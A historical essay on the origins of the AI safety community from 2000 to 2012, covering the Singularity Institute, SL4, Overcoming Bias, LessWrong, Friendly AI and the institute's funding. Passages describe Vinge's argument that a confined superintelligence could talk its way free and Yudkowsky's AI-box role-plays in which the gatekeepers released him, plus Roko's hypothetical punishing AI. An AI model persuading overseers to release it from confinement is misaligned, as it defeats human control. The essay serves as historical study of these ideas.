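# Origins of the AI Safety Community: The Singularity Institute, SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong (2000–2012)

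## What did the Singularity Institute's founders want in 2000, and why did they change course?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000. It was the first organisation devoted to making smarter-than-human AI safe, and in January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The people around it met first on mailing lists, then on the blog Overcoming Bias, and from 2009 on the website LessWrong. In 2000 the founders were in a hurry, and Yudkowsky, who did most of the institute's writing, wanted to build smarter-than-human AI within ten years. He later said that by the end of 2002 he had decided his early designs would have ended in disaster if they had worked.

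### The idea and the people

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid growth in ability an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would probably build the first such machine by the end of the century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

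Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human, after which the old ways of predicting the future would stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw no way to prevent it, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage and a ban would only let someone else get there first. He also thought that confining the machine would fail, because a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would have time to come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free.

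Vinge found eager readers among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the 1990s, and many of the institute's early supporters met on their mailing list. Arguments there could be careful. In September 1998, for example, Finney and Hanson (1998) debated how fast progress would be after a Singularity, and Hal Finney suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories faster than society could absorb them.

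Yudkowsky, born in September 1979 and mostly self-educated, was a regular on that list. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that people who gained enough superintelligence would all reach "the same truth", whatever ideas they started with. If that is right, nobody has to work out what a superintelligence should want, because it will find out for itself. He worried about a mind "running amuck" before it got that far, but he expected the dangerous period to be short. In August of the same year, in *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) told another member that it would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

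Yudkowsky had also grown impatient with talk. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate, restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He reported that the Extropians kept complaining that their own list had too little on what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the means to act. The new list would admit people with time, intelligence, influence or money. Because intelligent people were in oversupply, he was willing to admit any millionaire who thought they "might" be interested.

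### The Plan to Singularity

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had a plan. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the document itself, is about 400 kilobytes of text, and its argument begins with a danger other than AI.

The danger was nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky expected military nanotechnology to lead quickly to war, with most people on Earth among the casualties and some real chance that nothing in the Solar System would survive. He estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, perhaps earlier, and put AI at 2020 and "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer,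 at 2040. By those estimates, the weapons would arrive ten years before the AI that might prevent their use. Uploading was too far behind to catch up, but AI needed little investment and was fairly easy to speed up, so he thought the effort should go there. He therefore set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, but said explicitly that these were not the likeliest dates.

In the first of the plan's three stages, volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software, as others had done with the Linux operating system, because Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project with a realistic budget to build. Programmers would add modules to the core, each giving the system an understanding of one subject, such as cash flow or chess.

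Yudkowsky next wanted to create an industry that sold help with programming, beginning with an intelligent debugger, rather than artificial experts, a promise on which investors had already lost money. He argued that people have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for source code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter, and a program built to perceive code could save businesses a great deal of money. Companies would then pay to improve it, and as it got better at reading and writing programs, it would come closer to being able to rewrite itself.

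The last stage was what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, using what it gains from each redesign to carry out the next. A dedicated project would use the industry's tools and run the final version on rented supercomputers.

The plan required a nonprofit. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with one programmer working on a new programming language while he worked on the AI. He thought foundation grants might fund the early years. In the long run, he hoped the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, and he did not expect much from small donors. He advised supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He also said the project should keep copies of its work offshore and be prepared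 to move to Australia or even China.

The Plan lacks any worked-out concern with the AI's goals. Its long table of contents has headings on patents, volunteers and the emotions of transhumanism, but none on what goals the AI should have. The seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky wrote that, with nanotechnology coming, nobody could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". This fits the belief he had stated in March 1999 that every superintelligence would reach the same truth, which would leave speed as the only concern.

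### SL4

The first message on a new mailing list, SL4, was sent on 6 February 2000, five weeks after the Plan. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had drawn up to sort people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, explained in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* that readers have found their own level when the ones below look boring and the ones above look flaky. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what no longer shocked people, though many took it as a measure of what fascinated them. Someone at level two, for example, can think calmly about exploring the galaxy.

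In March 2000, the list's second month, a member posted a newspaper report about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who was warning that new technologies could bring "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, the head of a small software company, replied that he had an answer involving his company's software. A year later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Bill Joy again*, told the Extropians list that Joy's threats were more or less real but his remedies were unworkable. By April 2001, discussion on SL4 had moved closer to the institute's work. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* pointed newcomers to recent SL4 threads on an open-source seed AI, on how the public would react, and on how the institute should handle the press.

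An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written more than twenty years later, that the big question was whether a generally intelligent machine would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous. He did come to argue that, but his 1999 posts suggest the opposite view. The member admits to being hazy about dates, so the memoir probably merges several years. The debate did take place, and it began before the list's best years. In March 2000 the Extropians were already debating, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), whether a superintelligent "Power" would be indifferent to people or set out to exterminate them. Yudkowsky later took up Vinge's point about confinement in role-plays with SL4 members, in which he played an AI locked in a box. The human gatekeeper let him out in all three that Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence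 Research Institute* lists between 2002 and 2005.

### The institute and its programming language

Yudkowsky and the two Atkinses incorporated the institute under Georgia nonprofit law on 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins was an Internet entrepreneur, roughly the kind of recruit Yudkowsky had been looking for. Yudkowsky had written in the Plan that he was "extremely reluctant" to found anything, because he lacked the personality for it and saw his real job as building the AI.

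Most of the Plan went out of date within weeks. In a note added after the founding, Yudkowsky withdrew the open-source method and said that the AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would instead design the seed AI in three stages. This first change of course came from his new belief that the job needed fewer resources than he had thought, not from caution.

One piece of the Plan, a programming language called Flare, survived for a while. Flare was meant to represent a program, its data and ideally its running state in XML, a standard text format that lets anyone attach a further label to any element. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as calling existing tools for AI inadequate and promising that Flare would let an AI inspect and modify its own source code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Fwd: flare announcement*, named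 Dmitriy Myshkin as the project's leader that July. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, apparently without finishing the language. The only explanation on record, that attention had shifted to Friendly AI, comes from a 2011 copy of the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). The explanation is plausible, but the source is weak.

### Creating Friendly AI

In June 2001, a month before it launched Flare, the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a text of nearly book length. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, and applied the term to any system advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He asked how such a system could stay Friendly as it improved itself "perhaps far beyond" that point. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, since the AI would outgrow it.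 He also assumed, for safety's sake, that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so the protection had to come from the AI's own goals.

Yudkowsky did not think a list of rules would be enough to make an AI Friendly. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is in fact safer and send the cars there, without instruction from either party. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to handle moral questions in the same way. His ideal AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about "the Friendly action", and it would redesign itself if somebody later found a better philosophy of Friendliness.

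Yudkowsky's answer to a standard objection shows the weak point in his reasoning. A sceptic describes an AI that is asked to solve a hard mathematical problem and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens people only because they recognise the behaviour as unfriendly. He argued that an AI that fully understood how their minds recognise this might need no further safeguard. He may be right, but his answer assumes that somebody has already solved most of the problem by building an AI that understands human judgement and acts on it.

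### Late 2002

The fullest source on the next change of course is a memoir, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It describes how Yudkowsky looked back in late 2002 at the AI designs of "Eliezer1997" and saw what they would really have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had known about Friendly AI for some time and had not slowed down. He says he had never believed, at gut level, that the project could fail. He had imagined rivals getting there first and had built careful arguments for going as fast as possible, but the thought of his own mistake killing six billion people had not felt real. Now it did, and he concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. That was humiliating in his field, where people gave credit for writing code or for asking for money to write it.

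Yudkowsky was describing his own change of mind six years later and had good reason to tidy the story, but documents from the time partly support it. In April 2003 he still wanted to build an AI. He told SL4 that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. By that May, however, he was arguing with a critic of his published theory, and he wrote about the theory in a very different tone from the one he had used in 2001.

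Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the institute had left out politics. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would not help, since their employers could buy or seize the work. He thought only a public movement could force these owners to build AI that served everybody, and that it would need a government agency to inspect projects and enforce rules. He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not define words like "good" and "mistaken", so any owner could interpret them to suit itself.

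Yudkowsky (2003) replied point by point the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could easily choose fair ones. Anyone who didn't know how would get something other than what they asked for, so a fight over whose values go in is a fight over "who gets to commit suicide". He thought regulation could not help, because he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He conceded the criticism about undefined words, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing it was alarming that he did not have the full specification.

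Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who followed the exchange, suggested that Hibbard and Yudkowsky differed about speed, and this seems right. If one program can quickly improve itself beyond all others, inspectors are no use and the first mistake can't be corrected. If many AIs instead come into use gradually, each serving an owner, then Hibbard's question of who gives the orders is the main one. Yudkowsky granted that in such a world he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". Hibbard's forecast about ownership has proved good, since large companies with very expensive computers run the strongest systems. He later made a harsher charge, that the institute's people held the democratic process in contempt. Their documents give this some support. Yudkowsky had expected any rules Congress made to be "completely unworkable", and *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign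 on its contents page.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) filled one of the gaps he had conceded. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaced the part of the 2001 theory that says what a Friendly AI is for. In its main example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but his "volition" is to have box B, which he would have asked for had he known. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

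The AI acts only where these extended wishes agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on numbers, so a strong, settled preference held by a tenth of humanity can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Prohibitions need less agreement than commands. Yudkowsky says that if our unimaginably distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but quite a good one for not destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the wishes are too confused to read, the AI must not guess, but must leave the question open and either call a programmer or shut itself down.

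He was clear that this did not solve the hard part, which was to state any goal that an AI could pursue without wiping out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Until someone could prevent that, he wrote, the designer's intentions were irrelevant, and arguing about them was like planning the victory party before the battle. In this part of the argument, he set no target date and did not suggest that just any Singularity would do.

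### Did the institute turn to safety in 2005?

The documents contradict part of the simpler account that most readers meet. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* fairly describes the Plan when it says Yudkowsky founded the institute "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", but it wrongly says the institute turned to risk only in 2005.

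On its tax form for 2000 the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Charities file that form after the year is over, so it is not proof of what the founders were saying in July. But when the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, it already listed Friendly AI among its subjects of study and said it was starting to press the idea on other AI projects, in a statement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June. In spring 2004, with a film about Asimov's robots due that summer, Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) was recruiting volunteers for a campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe". The institute moved to California in 2005 and, at the end of that year, began a fundraiser in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations, but the wording on its tax forms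 did not change until 2007.

Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* is closer to the truth in describing a drift from creating friendly AI towards reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, though in 2010 the institute still described part of its mission as developing the theory of "safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". For most of the decade, the institute intended to build such an AI. But Yudkowsky revised his estimate of how hard it would be to make one safe, and so his view of whether to hurry. The evidence suggests he did so between late 2002 and the spring of 2003.

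### The dates that failed

No seed AI appeared in 2005 or 2010. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that these dates were targets, that they assumed an early start with substantial funding, and that the institute dropped the Plan within months of its founding. That answer does not apply to his forecast that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by about 2010, which he based on expert guesses and recent news. That deadline was his only reason for hurrying and for accepting whatever kind of Singularity came, and it passed with no nanotechnological weapons in sight. If anyone had been able to carry out the Plan, they would have taken a very large risk to escape a danger that did not exist.

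Critics have cited this record mainly to question his confidence. In a comment on the 2008 memoir, one reader asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his trust in his present thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. Another criticized his new caution, arguing that a project that never writes code can never fail a test. A third, apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone else would probably build it before anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first. In June 2022, a commenter linked to the memoir under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

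Yudkowsky writes about his earlier self as if he were someone else, explaining the errors of "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". By his account, his training as a rationalist began only when he recognised those errors. In 2003 and 2004 he still kept the idea of a seed AI that improves itself very fast, and he still had a low opinion of regulators, so a sceptic could dispute much besides the dates.

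## Why did an AI institute turn to teaching rationality?

Yudkowsky first took up teaching as a way to recruit. On 30 April 2003, he told SL4 that he hoped to attract programmers with a book on rationality. He had no blog or community of readers to justify at the time, so the message is useful evidence of his motive. Timelines quotes him as planning to cover "the underlying theory and specific human practice" of rationality.

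Eight years later he gave the mathematician John Baez a broader reason. He said in an interview that his long-term goals had not changed and that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to achieve them. But he had spent several years failing to win people over, which he compared to banging his head on a wall, and had concluded that he had to go back and explain the basics. He argued that AI research could not compete for support with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless people knew about certain biases and about expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He said the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining these basics.

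LessWrong's history page gives a less flattering account, in which Yudkowsky was often annoyed that people on SL4 could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and turned to research, then came back to teaching when he made less progress than he wanted. The accounts are compatible, but his intended students changed. In 2003 he was looking for a few programmers, and by 2011 he also wanted supporters who would choose his cause over a more appealing one.

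### A lesson in Bayes' theorem

Yudkowsky's essay *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, also from 2003, gives a fair idea of the teaching. It starts with a medical problem. One per cent of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without it. If a woman in this group has a positive mammogram, how likely is she to have cancer? Yudkowsky reported that most doctors say between 70 and 80 per cent.

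Take 10,000 such women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 also test positive. That makes roughly 1,030 positive results, of which 80 come from women with cancer, so the answer is about 7.8 per cent. As a formula:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

People who answer 80 per cent have forgotten how rare the disease is among the women tested. The test is still informative, since a positive result raises the probability almost eightfold. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to treat every belief this way, starting with a probability and adjusting it by a definite amount for each piece of evidence.

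The method is harder to apply to the institute's own subject. Hospitals have records of how many women have cancer, but nobody has records of how often a self-improving machine turns out badly. A reader has to use judgement to choose the starting figure, and two careful Bayesians can choose very different ones.

### Birds and extinction

One of the biases Yudkowsky mentioned to Baez was scope insensitivity, in which people's concern about a problem barely grows with its size. In the example he used on his blog, researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The first group was told that 2,000 birds were at stake, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and how much they offer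 depends on how that picture makes them feel.

Yudkowsky applied the point to human extinction in a chapter he wrote in 2005 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. If people will pay only eight dollars more to save a hundred times as many birds, they will not feel that a billion deaths are much worse than a million, and a charity that tries to prevent extinction will attract no more support than one with a good photograph. He thought the subject of extinction might also put people into a different frame of mind, in which someone who would never hurt a child can say that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive.

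Scope insensitivity is a good reason to distrust one's feelings about very large stakes. It is not enough reason to support the institute, because the expected value of a donation also depends on the chance that it changes the outcome. A donor without scope insensitivity could still think that chance too small to justify giving.

### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

Yudkowsky found his audience through Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had argued about the Singularity on the Extropian list in the 1990s. Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Its theme, according to *a brief history of lesswrong*, was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Hanson was especially interested in motives that people hide from themselves. He suggested, for example, that universities exist mainly to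 produce prestige, with knowledge as a by-product.

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, including the institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the economist Justin Wolfers; Hal Finney from the Extropian list; and Carl Shulman, who had played the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third AI-box game. The blog gave Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught writer, a much better platform than the mailing lists where he had spent years.

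He used it to write the Sequences, long runs of linked posts, often one a day. They cover biases, the ways words mislead, the explanation of complex things by their parts, quantum physics, ethics and AI. In *Penguicon & Blook*, a 2008 post, he said he would finish the long sequences on rationality before turning the material into a book, and that it was all taking longer than he expected. He completed the Sequences in April 2009, and MIRI published an edited version as an ebook in 2015, twelve years after he had told SL4 about his plan. Tom Chivers wrote in UnHerd (2020) that the ebook runs to about 600,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

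Some readers wrote their own short guides. *Overcoming Bias Summaries* (Zahra, 2009) reduces the early post "The Martial Art of Rationality" to the claim that rationality is "a technique to be trained". Other posts bore more directly on the case for the institute. LessWrong's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* gives the view in "Against Discount Rates" as being that we should not care less about the future than about the present.

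"Circular Altruism", from January 2008, shows how Yudkowsky argued. Five hundred people are in danger, and you can either save 400 of them for certain or take a 90 per cent chance of saving all 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Many people choose the certainty. It looks much less attractive when the same options are described in terms of deaths, so that either 100 people certainly die, or there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that all 500 do. The gamble saves 450 people on average, so Yudkowsky said to do the multiplication and act on the result.

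The advice runs into trouble when the probabilities are tiny, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out in a post called "Pascal's Mugging". In the post, a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is big enough, multiplying it by the probability that he is telling the truth seems to favor paying. Yudkowsky thought paying was absurd but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Anyone who suspected that the institute was also asking for money on the basis of a tiny chance of preventing enormous harm could have found the objection in its founder's posts.

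### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about what would happen once machines could help improve machines. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, with guest posts by Shulman and James Miller. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected very fast growth, but they disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that are good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the tools to itself and expects to outproduce the rest of the world before long. Hanson thought sensible investors would turn it down, and he gave a real example to support this. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the computer mouse and hypertext, set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His ideas spread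 throughout the computer industry, but his team did not take it over.

Hanson's broader argument came from economic history. Farming and industry each made the economy grow many times faster than before, but no single tribe or firm ended up with everything either time. He thought that after the next jump, the economy might double in weeks or months. But he also thought progress consists mostly of small improvements, too many for any one firm to make alone, so firms would go on buying and copying from each other.

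Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved the brain that invented them. An AI that rewrites itself does improve the inventor, which he thought had no precedent in economic history. As evidence, he pointed out that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans have gone to the Moon. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average and explodes if it sets off slightly more than one. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if self-improvement fell in the narrow range between the two and looked like ordinary growth.

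Hanson replied that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely because they could copy from each other, which supports the case for sharing. He also distrusted theories of self-improvement that nobody had tested on easier cases, whereas many people had used and checked economists' ideas about growth. Yudkowsky answered that human brains stayed the same throughout the record of economic growth, so that record is a poor guide to a period when the thinker itself changes. I think this was the crux of their disagreement, and neither persuaded the other.

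### LessWrong

By early 2009 Yudkowsky wanted a site where readers could write posts as well as comment on his. A test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February so that he could try out registration, threaded comments and voting. Members could post from 5 March. He filled the site with his old posts from Overcoming Bias, which became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong's software was modelled on Reddit's. Members voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes on a person's writing added up to a public score called karma. At first Yudkowsky asked members not to discuss the Singularity or advanced AI, so that the site would stay focused on rationality. Members soon began to organise meetups in their own cities. By late 2012 some people who considered themselves part of the community went to meetups but rarely looked at the site. The online community was never very large. By LessWrong's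 own account, the site peaked at a little over 15,000 pageviews a day.

Members ran surveys, beginning in 2009. The later figures here come from *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results*.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Male | 96.4% | 89% | 89.2% |
| Female | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Chose unfriendly AI as the top catastrophic risk | not reported | 16.5% | 13.5% |
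| Had been to a meetup | not reported | 231 people | 320 people |

These people chose to answer, and about half of the 2012 group read the site without writing anything, so the percentages describe the readership loosely. It is still surprising that, after years of posts by the founder of an AI-risk institute, more respondents picked an engineered pandemic than AI in both years, and that environmental collapse also ranked above AI in 2012.

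However, a member who reanalysed the 2011 answers found that people who had more karma, had read more of the Sequences and had spent more time on the site were more likely to name unfriendly AI and expected the Singularity sooner. The posts may have persuaded them, or people already worried about AI may have read more and stayed longer, but we can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

It is even harder to say whether members had become more rational. In 2011 the organiser asked them what year Newton published his *Principia* and how confident they were in their answers, and they did better than a general comparison group. In 2012 he asked what year Thomas Bayes was born. Of those who were about 50 per cent sure, only 17 per cent came within twenty years, and experienced members did no better than the rest. The organiser called the results "atrocious" and asked, "what are we even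 doing here?" One date a year is a poor test, since a question that misleads everybody makes everybody look overconfident, so the good result in 2011 deserves as much caution as the bad one in 2012.

### Recruits and Harry Potter

Teaching rationality helped the institute find people. In its account of 2009, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it there. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered LessWrong readers room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no other stipend. In February 2011, the staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the next round of the fellows programme would be a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to mid-August. Such training later moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

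Yudkowsky's most effective advertisement was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began to publish online a chapter at a time in February 2010. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts knowing about experiments and cognitive biases and applies that knowledge to magic. In 2011, 196 survey respondents said the story had brought them to LessWrong, and in 2012, 262 did, or 22 per cent. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the story.

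All this took up much of Yudkowsky's time, though he was the person who was supposed to be solving the problem. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a defender of the institute conceded that he had done a disproportionate share of its work on Friendly AI and had been "heavily occupied" with the blogs and his book for several years. The 2003 plan was to write a book and get programmers. By 2011 the institute had readers, fellows and donors, but Yudkowsky told Baez that he still had to finish the book and then spend at least a year studying mathematics.

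### "EY cult"

Asked in the 2012 survey to describe LessWrong in 140 characters, one member wrote "EY cult", after Yudkowsky's initials, and another wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". Outsiders made the same charge seriously. Baez, who liked Yudkowsky's work, made a milder version of it in his introduction to the interview. He wrote that people with different visions of the future do most of their serious thinking with like-minded people, and each group ends up more confident than an outsider would find reasonable.

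The episode that critics cite most began on 23 July 2010, when a member called Roko suggested in a post that a future AI built to do good might have a reason to punish people who had known it was possible but had not done all they could to help create it. His reasoning was that the fear of punishment would make them help, which meant that only people who had heard the argument would be in danger. Yudkowsky rebuked him angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for years. The idea became famous as "Roko's basilisk". Yudkowsky later explained that he had not believed the argument, but was shocked that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would publish it. He admitted that he had failed to make this clear at the time. His explanation is believable, but the ban showed that one man could remove a topic from a forum devoted to open reasoning, and it let outsiders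 assume that members took the threat seriously.

Other criticism stayed up on LessWrong. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* a member wrote that he could not tell whether the site's ideas rested on evidence or were merely consistent with each other, as good fiction is. He also asked why Yudkowsky was the only "semi-popular person" aware of so great a danger. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* went further and argued that the staff's implausible claims were discrediting the whole effort to prevent extinction, so that donating to the institute did harm. Shulman thought the institute had done some damage of this kind but more good. GiveWell's critical review of the institute became one of the most popular posts on the site.

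Members also pointed to the surveys. When one suggested that the low figure for unfriendly AI in 2011 looked bad for the institute, another replied that people would have taken a high figure as proof of groupthink. In 2012, respondents disagreed with Yudkowsky by 435 to 261 on a thought experiment in which he favoured torturing one person over giving an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. He had more support on his own subject, the Singularity, where 85 of the 114 people who took a side between him and Hanson in 2009 chose him. Chivers, who has written a book about the community, calls its members strange and "sometimes paranoid" but does not think it is a cult. The surveys support his view of the wider readership, but they are less reassuring about the committed core, whose views on AI were closer to Yudkowsky's.

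## Who paid for the institute, and was its work judged worth the money?

A few wealthy people provided most of the institute's money. It began to take tax-deductible donations in April 2001, but its income stayed small for years. At the end of 2004 it had about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong member's study of its yearly tax forms. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky in research grants. Because he was also an officer, it stated on the forms that none of this money came from public donations. The most likely source is the Atkinses, but how much they gave is unclear. The institute had few other people to pay. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002 and had no executive director until Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004.

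Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, increased the scale of the institute's funding. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and they gave enough to receive the full match. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These three gifts made up most of that year's donations. The member who studied the tax forms had expected many small gifts from futurists, and wrote that he must have been mistaken.

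The next matching offer came from Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur. They matched donations up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists both men and Thiel's foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

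| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 |
| Donations | 756 | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 |
| Income from events and services | 159 | 282 | 295 | 1 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 0 | 332 | 366 |
| Spending | 645 | 956 | 1,314 | 702 |
| Net assets at year end | 440 | 430 | 752 | 1,778 |

### What the money bought

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the Silicon Valley millionaires whose support Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000. Thiel first offered to match donations ten months later.

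The Singularity Summit, which the institute started with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was its most public activity. It held the first at Stanford in May 2006 and the next six in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for tickets and look for sponsors, and in 2010 the event made a surplus. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists Kurzweil, the AI researcher Peter Norvig, the writer Douglas Hofstadter and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram among the speakers. It also credits the Summit with attracting people who went on to do relevant work, such as the philosopher David Chalmers. Attracting them was some return on an event that paid for itself, but most of the speakers had no particular interest in Friendly AI.

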